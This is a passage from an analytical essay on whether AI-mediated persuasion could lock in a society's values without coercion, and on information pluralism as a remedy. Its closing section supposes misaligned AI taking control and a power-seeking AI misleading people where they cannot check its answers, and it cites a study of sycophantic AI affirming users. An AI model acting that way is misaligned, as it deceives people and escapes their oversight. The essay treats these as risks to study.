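| The origin of Covid-19 | Claims that a platform allows | The platform, following health authorities | Loss of accounts | 107 days, for the rule rather than a belief | Investigators who did not need the platform | Evidence about one rule |
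| Textbooks and AI tutors | What children learn | The state and its schools | Compulsory attendance and exams | About 60 years after Nazi schooling | Families who disagree; foreign news | Evidence for textbooks, scenario for tutors |
| AI writing tools | Words and arguments on offer | Developers | No | About three years for some words; opinions only shortly after writing | People noticing; new models | Experiments, and a model of how words spread |

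No case combines long persistence, wide agreement and a complete absence of punishment. The two longest records, from the German pogrom towns and from Nazi schooling, show differences between groups, but no group came close to unanimity. The cases that clearly involve no punishment are models, scenarios or experiments that lasted months at most. Their records are short partly because the technology is new. Nobody could have followed a chatbot's influence for 60 years, so the lack of longer records is not evidence that the influence fades.

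When a state is involved, it mostly coerces suppliers or makes children attend lessons, rather than coercing people over their opinions. Most of what weakened a belief came from outside the system that maintained it, such as migrants, foreign newspapers, independent scientists or a friend from another community. How long entrenchment lasts may therefore depend mainly on how the system handles outside influences.

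Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have brought down governments: rebellion, ageing and death, new technology, and outside intervention. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with AGI could escape all four. The list is also a test of how far control over belief could replace force.

### Rebellion

Control over belief could best replace force in preventing rebellion, because people rebel when they want something different. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups that a government's essential supporters, such as its army, launch or allow from uprisings that succeed despite those supporters. They argue that loyal AI systems and overwhelming strength could guard against both. A government whose soldiers and citizens sincerely shared its values would not need either one to prevent rebellion.

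A government can also survive a lot of disbelief among its citizens. Foreign news made the Beijing students more critical of their government, but no more likely to report taking part in protests.

But persuasion always misses some people. In a country of 100 million adults, a campaign that convinced 99% would leave a million dissenters. A million scattered people might never rise up, but a coup needs only a small group in the right posts. In China, the well connected are among those who most easily get around the firewall. A ruler who relies on teachers and chatbots can only estimate how many such dissenters there are, unlike the designers of whole populations that MacAskill describes.

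Weapons of mass destruction would make even a few dissenters more dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation might need extensive surveillance to prevent worldwide destruction, whether or not it wanted to lock in its values. Even a contented society might therefore already have the means of enforcement, and its rulers could use them if persuasion began to fail.

### Ageing and death

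Force can do little to keep leaders from dying, so control over belief has less force to replace here. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age matters, while the most secure regimes change course mainly when a leader dies.

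Teaching is the usual way to pass values to successors, but it copies them imperfectly, as China's new textbooks did.

If people lived much longer, a society would have to pass on its values less often. MacAskill also discusses a more radical possibility, that people could edit their own beliefs and preferences. Digital people could do this by changing their code, and biological people might eventually do it by altering their brains. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of their faith that no evidence would ever change their mind. Some edits would also make people unwilling to undo them. For example, someone could make themselves want to obey a particular teacher and also want to keep that desire.

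MacAskill expects that some communities would put strong social pressure on their members to make such changes. Disapproval alone is not coercion as defined here, so a community could fix its beliefs this way without punishing anyone. Self-editing goes far beyond persuasion, but people would presumably use it to fix the beliefs they already had, so whatever had shaped those beliefs in the preceding years could have permanent effects.

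### New technology

Inventions can change which values are useful and which ideas spread. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press later helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to end once a society has invented every major technology, or sooner if one group becomes so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

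Control over belief would provide neither condition. It might lead people to do without an invention, but this is risky if other societies have it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

AI assistants could also slow people's response to new conditions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates a sudden, extreme change in circumstances. People adapt quickly when their assistants pull them only weakly towards their old values. If the pull is strong, they remain badly adapted and keep using the assistants because the assistants still agree with them. The paper describes these people as trapped, but its equations imply a slow recovery. With the standard settings and no random variation or further changes, people close half the gap in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with a weak pull and 80 with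 a strong one. The simulation ended only 120 steps after the change.

The effect is greater if institutions follow public opinion, because people who are slow to change then also slow the institutions they would have adapted to. The paper calls this "double stagnation". Suppose that circumstances would change at speed *v* if public opinion had no effect on them, and that institutions follow opinion with strength *k*. As before, *w* is the influence of circumstances on people's values, *a* is the assistant's pull and *u* is the rate at which it updates its picture of the user. The actual speed of change is

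v / (1 + (k/w)(1 + a/u))

With *w* and *k* both at 0.05 and *u* at 0.1, society changes at half of *v* without assistants, a third of *v* when *a* is 0.1, and a seventh of *v* when *a* is 0.5. Change never stops completely, so a sevenfold slowdown could prolong an injustice for generations but would not lock in a society's values.

### Outside rivals

Control over belief looks weakest against an outside power with different values. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it, and agreement among its subjects would not have stopped them. This threat could fade if, as MacAskill describes, technology made territory so much easier to defend than to attack that even weak countries were safe. Such a country would still rely on weapons at its borders, but it would not have to punish its citizens for what they thought.

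Even if a state's borders were secure, its people could still compare their society with others. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously "richer and happier". But East Germans who watched West German television reportedly became more supportive of communism, so comparison does not always have this effect. A rival that made its news available would also have to create demand for it, as Chen and Yang's newsletters and quizzes did in Beijing.

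AI could make persuasion much cheaper. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models elites who need majority support for their policies and can pay to change public opinion. The more people they try to move, the more each additional person costs. An elite with no rival does not know which policy it will want next, so if it changes opinion at all, it does so towards an even split, where a small push is enough to win either way. Cheap persuasion would therefore not necessarily make rulers want to entrench anything. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a majority that would be too expensive for the other to overturn, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock".

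Cheaper persuasion can also break a semi-lock. Suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the share of people persuaded, and a rival values getting its way just enough to pay for persuading 25% of the public. A majority above 75% is then safe from a rival that has one chance to act. If the cost of persuading any given share falls to less than a quarter of its original level, persuading more than half the public becomes worthwhile for the rival, and even unanimous support is no longer safe.

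In this model both elites can reach the public, whereas a firewall is meant to keep a rival's messages out. Blocking those messages usually requires coercing someone, such as the companies that would carry them. The alternative is for every powerful country to come to hold much the same values. None of the eight cases comes close to that, although countries that all relied on the same few AI models might move towards it.

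### How the three claims fare

Entrenchment can very probably begin without coercion. People adopt chatbots by choice, and in experiments, writing assistants have changed the opinions of people who were free to ignore every suggestion. These experiments don't show a whole society losing touch with the alternatives, but that further step doesn't seem to require punishment either.

There is much less reason to think that entrenchment can last without maintenance. The German towns come closest to an example, though local customs may have helped sustain beliefs there. Some beliefs may last for centuries without organised maintenance, but very few would survive a million years of shocks.

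The claim that a society's values could stay fixed without coercion is the hardest to judge, because the large systems that states have run all used some coercion. AI could reduce the need for it. A government that taught every child through its own AI tutor would have no textbook publishers to threaten, but it would still have to deal with anyone who offered a different tutor. It could ban the competing tutor, which would be coercive, or rely on families not wanting it, just as the camps in Gooen's story last because their members do not want anything else.

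### Whether stable AI goals are a hidden premise

One objection is that AI systems could teach the same values for centuries only if their own goals stayed the same. Control over belief would then depend on keeping AI systems' values from drifting, the step that Finnveden and colleagues consider less certain. It would not be a separate route to lock-in, because it would differ from their account only in having no police.

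*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* partly supports this objection. In its basic model, assistants have only the values they learn from their users. If circumstances stop changing, the assistant's picture of its user's values catches up with the values themselves, and its pull on them disappears. An assistant that keeps learning from its users can therefore delay a change in their values but cannot prevent it. The paper also models assistants whose developer gives them a fixed set of values. Their pull does not disappear, and it makes communities more alike even when those communities have little contact with one another. Maintaining a society's values permanently seems to require that at least one part of the system does not learn from the people whose values it maintains.

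Users themselves might be that part. If they kept choosing AI systems that preserved their beliefs and abandoned any that drifted from them, no single system would need a lasting goal. A newspaper can keep the same politics for a century in much the same way, because readers will cancel their subscriptions if it changes sides.

Some evidence suggests that people choose in this way. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check political headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. But the choice did not protect false beliefs. When the chosen chatbot correctly identified a false headline, people's trust in that headline fell by 0.85 points on average on a five-point scale. In a companion experiment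 where people had to use both chatbots, the one they saw as politically distant was as effective against false headlines as the one they saw as closer.

The experiment's conditions favoured accuracy. Both chatbots had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, and they judged most headlines correctly. When they wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about a point, so a less accurate partisan chatbot could mislead the people who chose it.

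Fact-checking cannot settle who behaved badly in a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who received affirmation rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This demand for affirmation is closer to the kind that could maintain values, although Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do after one conversation.

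User choice is a weaker safeguard over longer periods because people can compare an AI system only with what they believe now. If a community and its assistants changed together slowly enough, nobody would have a reason to switch assistants, and after a thousand years the community might hold quite different values without having noticed. It could guard against this by keeping an original copy of its AI and regularly consulting it, as Finnveden and colleagues propose for their institution. But then it would be relying on an AI system with stable values after all, even if everyone followed its advice willingly.

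So the objection seems right about lock-in that lasts for millions of years. It is much weaker for lock-in that lasts a few decades, because users can maintain a set of beliefs for that long by using a series of different systems.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A few decades of security might be enough for a government to entrench itself permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself secure for only ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The outcome could therefore become irreversible long before the technology for permanent lock-in exists.

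If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. With a 10% chance of failure in each period, a government would have only about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved each period, the government's overall chance of survival would be about 81%. To reach escape velocity, a government has to keep lowering its chance of failure from one period to the next, which would be hard to do through persuasion alone.

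Finnveden and colleagues also think that stability could grow gradually. Its builders would not have to commit all the resources at the start, wait until all the technology existed, or even know which values they wanted to fix. There might be no identifiable moment when lock-in happened.

This suggests a mixed route in which control over belief comes before enforcement. Suppose most people in a powerful country spend 20 years relying on AI assistants that make one set of values seem obvious. The country then builds AGI and has to decide what its robot police and soldiers should uphold. Voters freely choose a constitution based on the values they know, and the machines enforce it from then on. MacAskill mentions a similar possibility in which the whole world agrees on minimal moral norms that lead to more thorough lock-in later.

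The mixed route requires far less control over belief than permanent entrenchment does. Twenty years is well within the range of the German evidence. The values need majority support only when the decision is made, and they may need only the support of the few people who make it. Kunievsky's lone elite prefers a divided public because the elite may want to change course later. An irreversible decision would remove that motive, because there would be no later vote to win. Once in place, the machines could also deal with rebels and foreign rivals more reliably than persuasion can.

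MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have started something similar. They put liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted for more than 250 years in what he calls "modified but recognisable form". If the United States built superintelligence first and based a world order on those values, they could last far longer. The early part of this history fits the mixed route, since elected conventions approved the constitution after public debate and courts then enforced it. But the original document also protected slavery, which Americans abolished only after a civil war. The constitution let later generations change what their country stood for, while an AGI ordered to apply its authors' exact intentions might not.

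The mixed route could still fail before enforcement began. Opponents would know that the decision was permanent, so they would have strong reason to campaign hard against it, using their own persuasive AI. The officials and engineers who wrote the machines' instructions might also have read more widely than the voters and come to want something else.

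## What this would change about preventing value lock-in

People who want to prevent value lock-in usually prioritize giving AI systems safe goals and stopping any person, company or state from gaining overwhelming power. Both priorities make sense if lock-in requires a dominant institution whose AI systems obey it. If control over belief can help lock in a society's values, a third priority would be information pluralism, which means that people can reach several independent sources, models and institutions of knowledge and have some reason to trust them.

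In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that AI safety research should widen in roughly this direction. They say it has concentrated on the behaviour of individual models and on sudden catastrophes, and has few ways to measure what happens when a whole society relies on models that each behave well. They present this as an addition to existing safety work, not a replacement.

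### How much of the risk pluralism could affect

Nobody knows how likely value lock-in is, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let *h* be the chance of lock-in that people or AI systems enforce, and *s* the chance of permanent lock-in by belief alone. Let *f* be the share of *h* that depends on beliefs having become entrenched first, as in the mixed route, where voters freely choose the values that machines later enforce. Pluralism then bears on

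s + fh

If *h* is 10%, *s* is 1% and *f* is 30%, this comes to 1% + 3% = 4%. Someone who thinks that belief alone could never lock in a society's values would still put the figure at 3%, the part that comes through the enforced route. The case for pluralism therefore does not depend much on whether belief alone could be enough.

The usual priorities would still come first, because they bear on all of *h*, or 10%. Pluralism would bear on a risk of *s* + *fh*, which is greater than *h* only if *s* is greater than (1 − *f*)*h*. The table shows *s* + *fh* for other values of *s* and *f*, with *h* still at 10%.

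| | *f* = 10% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 60% | *f* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| *s* = 4% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| *s* = 7% | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| *s* = 9% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

The order reverses if the figure is above 10%. With *s* at 1%, exceeding that threshold would require more than 90% of enforced lock-in to depend on earlier entrenchment. With *f* at 30%, *s* would have to be above 7%, which is hard to defend because no known case of long persistence was completely free of punishment. To last for millions of years, lock-in by belief also seems to need AI systems with stable goals, so work on AI goals probably affects part of *s* as well.

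The comparison also depends on how easily each risk can be reduced. In the first example, removing a tenth of the risk that pluralism affects would lower the total by 0.4 percentage points. The same effort spent on the usual priorities would have to remove 4% of *h* to do as well. The next grant could therefore be better spent on pluralism, even if most of the money should not be.

Much depends on *f*. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (rosehadshar, 2026) makes the most direct argument that *f* is large. The post lists four ways in which democracies have broken down. A strong party can capture the legislature, or a populist president can bypass other institutions by appealing directly to voters. Both need a majority, which would be hard to win if people correctly understood their own interests. An executive can also seize power, or elites can collude,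 and public understanding does less to stop either.

The post cites mixed historical evidence. One group of researchers found that freedom of expression is usually among the first things lost when a democracy declines, but others describe leaders who first took control of the courts or weakened the separation of powers. If leaders usually take control of the courts first, control over information may help a power grab without being what makes it possible, and *f* would be lower. The post is also a half-hour note that deliberately gives only the favourable side.

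One of its points is that some tools for better reasoning would help even if only a few judges, journalists or officials used them. This is especially relevant to value lock-in, which depends on what powerful actors believe. But a tool that only powerful people have could also help them outmanoeuvre everyone else.

### What pluralism would require

Independent sources have to be easy to use as well as legal. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that asking an AI system is becoming easier than using alternatives such as libraries, so people are less likely to meet views that the system does not offer, even without censorship. Keeping the alternatives available would not be enough, since the students in Beijing mostly ignored foreign news until Chen and Yang encouraged them to read it. A policy of pluralism would also have to create demand for independent sources, for example by having assistants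 point users to good sources that disagree with the answer.

Somebody also has to produce those sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, calls for more investment in journalists, librarians, academics and teachers, whose original work AI systems depend on.

Some experimental evidence supports having several models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each round, Hodel and West measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

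A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had learned from all the data, but it deteriorated quickly as it kept learning from its own output. Over ten rounds, four copies did best on average, while 16 copies started badly and improved. In a 20-round test, the best number of copies kept rising. Adding 10% genuine text in each round slowed the deterioration, but the number of copies mattered more.

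This result concerns errors in predicting text, not differences in values. The copies had the same design and were thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. The result still suggests that pluralism could mean lower quality at first, since each of several models may start out worse than a single one trained on everything. Each buyer would then have a reason to choose the best model and leave diversity to others. Governments are large enough to use several suppliers instead, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend. They argue that a government that relies on one company's model gives that company some of its authority over values.

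However, counting AI models is not enough. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study of researchers who use AI, concludes that AI's effects depend as much on how people organise their research as on how developers design the tools.

Views can also disappear when developers train models on human feedback. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer one answer to a moral question and 30% prefer another. A model that learns to give whichever answer more people prefer will always give the first. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises several studies in which training on human preferences had this kind of effect, concentrating models' survey answers on a few options. Developers could keep the ratings of different groups separate and check whether each group's views survive training. They could also label human-written text, so that models are not trained on their own earlier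 output as if it were new evidence.

Marchal and colleagues want schools to teach pupils to question what AI systems tell them, as a basic civic skill like reading. Pupils who doubt an AI tutor would also need human teachers to ask. If every family chose its own AI tutor, each child would still have only one, even though the country would have many.

Archives matter because later generations can only reconsider what has survived. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and heritage organisations would check and maintain. They also suggest simulating an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event, to see whether a network of AI systems would notice and correct it. But an archive that admits only knowledge that has passed its curators' checks may exclude arguments that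 later generations would accept. An archive meant to prevent lock-in should therefore also keep rejected ideas, along with the reasons for rejecting them.

### Tools for checking claims

Yang and colleagues describe three ways AI can damage a society's thinking: by persuading and manipulating people, by doing their thinking for them, and by creating feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas. They expect these to reinforce one another, so their proposed solutions cover the design of AI systems, how people use them, institutions and economic incentives.

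One argument for acting early is that both good and bad habits of forming beliefs could reinforce themselves, so the early direction may matter a great deal. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden worries that if these habits get bad enough, people may lose the judgement they need to switch to better ones. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that deceiving a population used to require many willing helpers, and that people gradually learned to resist each new method. AI could do the helpers' work and change what people see faster than they adapt. This argument relies on historical comparisons, such as cults and the Scientific Revolution, and nobody has measured how strong these effects would be with AI.

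The most concrete proposals are in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which describes five tools:

- notes that add context to misleading material anywhere on the internet;
- software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences;
- records of how reliable a public figure's past statements have been;
- tests of whether AI systems flatter, manipulate or favour their makers;
- a way to trace any claim back to its original evidence.

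Some of these tools would already be affordable. Forethought estimated in December 2025 that writing a note would cost between 1 and 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting everything one person reads in an hour would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. The greater difficulty is getting people to use the tools and trust the right ones.

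The evidence so far shows mainly that such tools are feasible. Bots already write some of the notes on the social network X, for example, and readers find some of them helpful. Nobody has shown that the tools make a society's beliefs less entrenched. X shows a note only if readers from across the political spectrum find it useful, which keeps out partisan notes but also means that no note would appear against a belief that almost everyone shares.

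Most of these tools check facts. The closest to a tool for values is the Socratic coach in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which would help people reflect on difficult situations and understand themselves. Such a coach would also be very well placed to influence them.

Tracing claims has a different danger. Marchal and colleagues want secure records of who or what produced each piece of content, but acknowledge that these could assist surveillance. A government could use them to find the author of a dissenting claim, so a badly designed system could make enforcement easier even if it weakened control over belief.

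Trust in the tools could also become a form of entrenchment, which Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and come to trust tools that many others have adopted, so a mediocre early product could keep its lead by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought's main remedy is to make the tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also suggests that organisations without the money to build their own could publish evaluations of other organisations' tools.

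Forethought also wants people to start using good tools early, although this could create the problem it describes. It replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. This is fair if the people who follow the advice build something better than what would otherwise have come first. Inspection also has a weakness, because users whose favourite tool has taught them to distrust outsiders will not believe an outside auditor.

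### Training models to give several views

Developers can also try to build pluralism into a single model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. With Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. With steerable pluralism, it can faithfully take on a particular perspective. With distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

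These would affect entrenchment very differently. Steerable models could give each of Gooen's rival camps an assistant steered to its own views. A distributional model would give answers in the same proportions as the population's existing opinions, so if 95% of people accepted an injustice, only about one answer in twenty would question it. Overton pluralism looks the most useful, because everyone who asks would see the alternatives.

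Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this. Each question had a reference list of viewpoints, and software matched each viewpoint in the model's answer to at most one on the list. The main reward was the share of the list that the answer covered, so an answer that matched four of ten viewpoints scored 0.4. A smaller reward went to answers whose viewpoints differed from one another. Without it, the model padded its answers to increase coverage.

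After training, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 on a separate test of how well answers represent people's views, compared with 0.337 when Fu and colleagues only instructed it to give several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a much larger model that OpenAI has since superseded, scored 0.441 with instructions alone. By this measure, even the best of these models left out more than half of what it should have covered.

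A language model wrote the original viewpoints in the reference lists and people reviewed them afterwards, so the small models partly learned to match another model's output. A list compiled this way would probably also miss rare arguments, as the models in Kim and colleagues' study did.

Covering the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time, has a deeper limitation. A model that covers today's window perfectly would help keep existing disagreements alive, but it could leave out the next objection to something everybody accepts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking separately whether a model includes positions that few people hold. It also suggests using different reference lists for different groups, because whoever compiles a list decides what counts as a reasonable view.

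Asking an assistant to be neutral is no substitute for asking it to cover many viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral. An assistant can stay neutral by giving a bland answer that leaves out the positions people actually hold.

Fu and colleagues tested the answers but not their effect on readers. People might read six viewpoints and keep the one they started with.

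### Sealed communities and false beliefs

A society can contain many views while each of its members encounters only one, as would happen if it were split into ten sealed communities, each with a different source. Forethought describes a future in which people withdraw into bubbles that AI systems filter so thoroughly that they rarely meet an outside perspective. Pluralism should therefore be measured by how many sources each person can reach and has some reason to trust, rather than by how many views the society contains. Hodel and West's experiment does not support isolation either, since each model learned from text written by all the models.

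This answer makes pluralism harder to achieve. A government can fund newspapers and archives without forcing anyone to read them, but opening a closed community may mean overruling parents or religious leaders. Compulsory schooling already overrules them to some extent. Anyone who wants pluralism without coercion will have to accept that some adults choose isolation, and focus on making sure their children can meet outsiders and leave.

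Pluralism can also protect falsehoods. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to explore flat-Earth theory. An assistant that explained the theory in depth and without judgement would satisfy the user's curiosity, but might make the theory look respectable. They suggest that the assistant add the wider context and then let the user decide how to continue.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly argues that covering many viewpoints must be combined with checking that they are valid. Pluralism requires that people outside the institution that judges a claim can examine the evidence and challenge the judgement, not that every claim gets equal space. Facebook changed its rule on the origin of Covid-19 because outsiders could do this. The flat Earth theory does badly under these conditions because anyone can check it, but claims that nobody can check will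 do better, and pluralism has no good remedy for them.

### Values that may deserve entrenching

Few people would regret a future in which slavery could never return. A society that stays open to every change can also change for the worse, especially if someone with a lot of money and very persuasive AI wants it to. Marchal and colleagues come close to this argument in suggesting that all AI systems could have a non-negotiable baseline, such as refusing to produce material that incites violence or poses an immediate danger to public health. However, their baseline restricts what AI systems do and leaves people free to believe what they like.

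The main difficulty is that people have been confident about values their descendants rejected. Suppose a society is 95% likely to be right about each value it wants to make permanent, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of having made no mistake is about 86% with three values but only about 36% with twenty, which favours making very few values permanent.

A society can also protect a value without protecting the belief behind it from argument. For example, it could make slavery extremely hard to legalise and still let people read what defenders of slavery wrote. Later generations would then know why the rule exists, and could notice if it was too narrow because it left out some kinds of forced labour.

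Pluralism is itself a candidate for the list. Marchal and colleagues think that people with different aims could at least agree on procedures that keep the AI systems a society relies on for knowledge transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by a single owner. Making even these procedures permanent would exclude some futures, such as one in which everybody accepts a single religious authority. But it would exclude far fewer than making a full set of values permanent, and people could still discover their mistakes.

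### Misaligned AI

All of this may be irrelevant if AI systems with goals of their own take control, since human opinion would then hardly matter. This possibility is part of *h*, and it lowers the figure for pluralism. If half of the 10% came from misaligned AI and did not depend on entrenched human beliefs, while *f* stayed at 30% for the other half, pluralism would bear on 2.5% instead of 4%.

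It might still help a little against misaligned AI. Forethought points out that an AI system seeking power could mislead people wherever they can't check its answers. A second, independent system could expose it, unless both had the same fault, which might happen if their developers used similar data and methods. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that making AI safe requires functioning institutions that decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it.

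However, one kind of pluralism could make misalignment more likely. If more companies build the most powerful models, it is more likely that one of them will make a catastrophic mistake, and competition may leave each with less time for safety. This is a reason to be careful about adding more of these companies, but not about adding more newspapers, schools, archives or independent evaluators.
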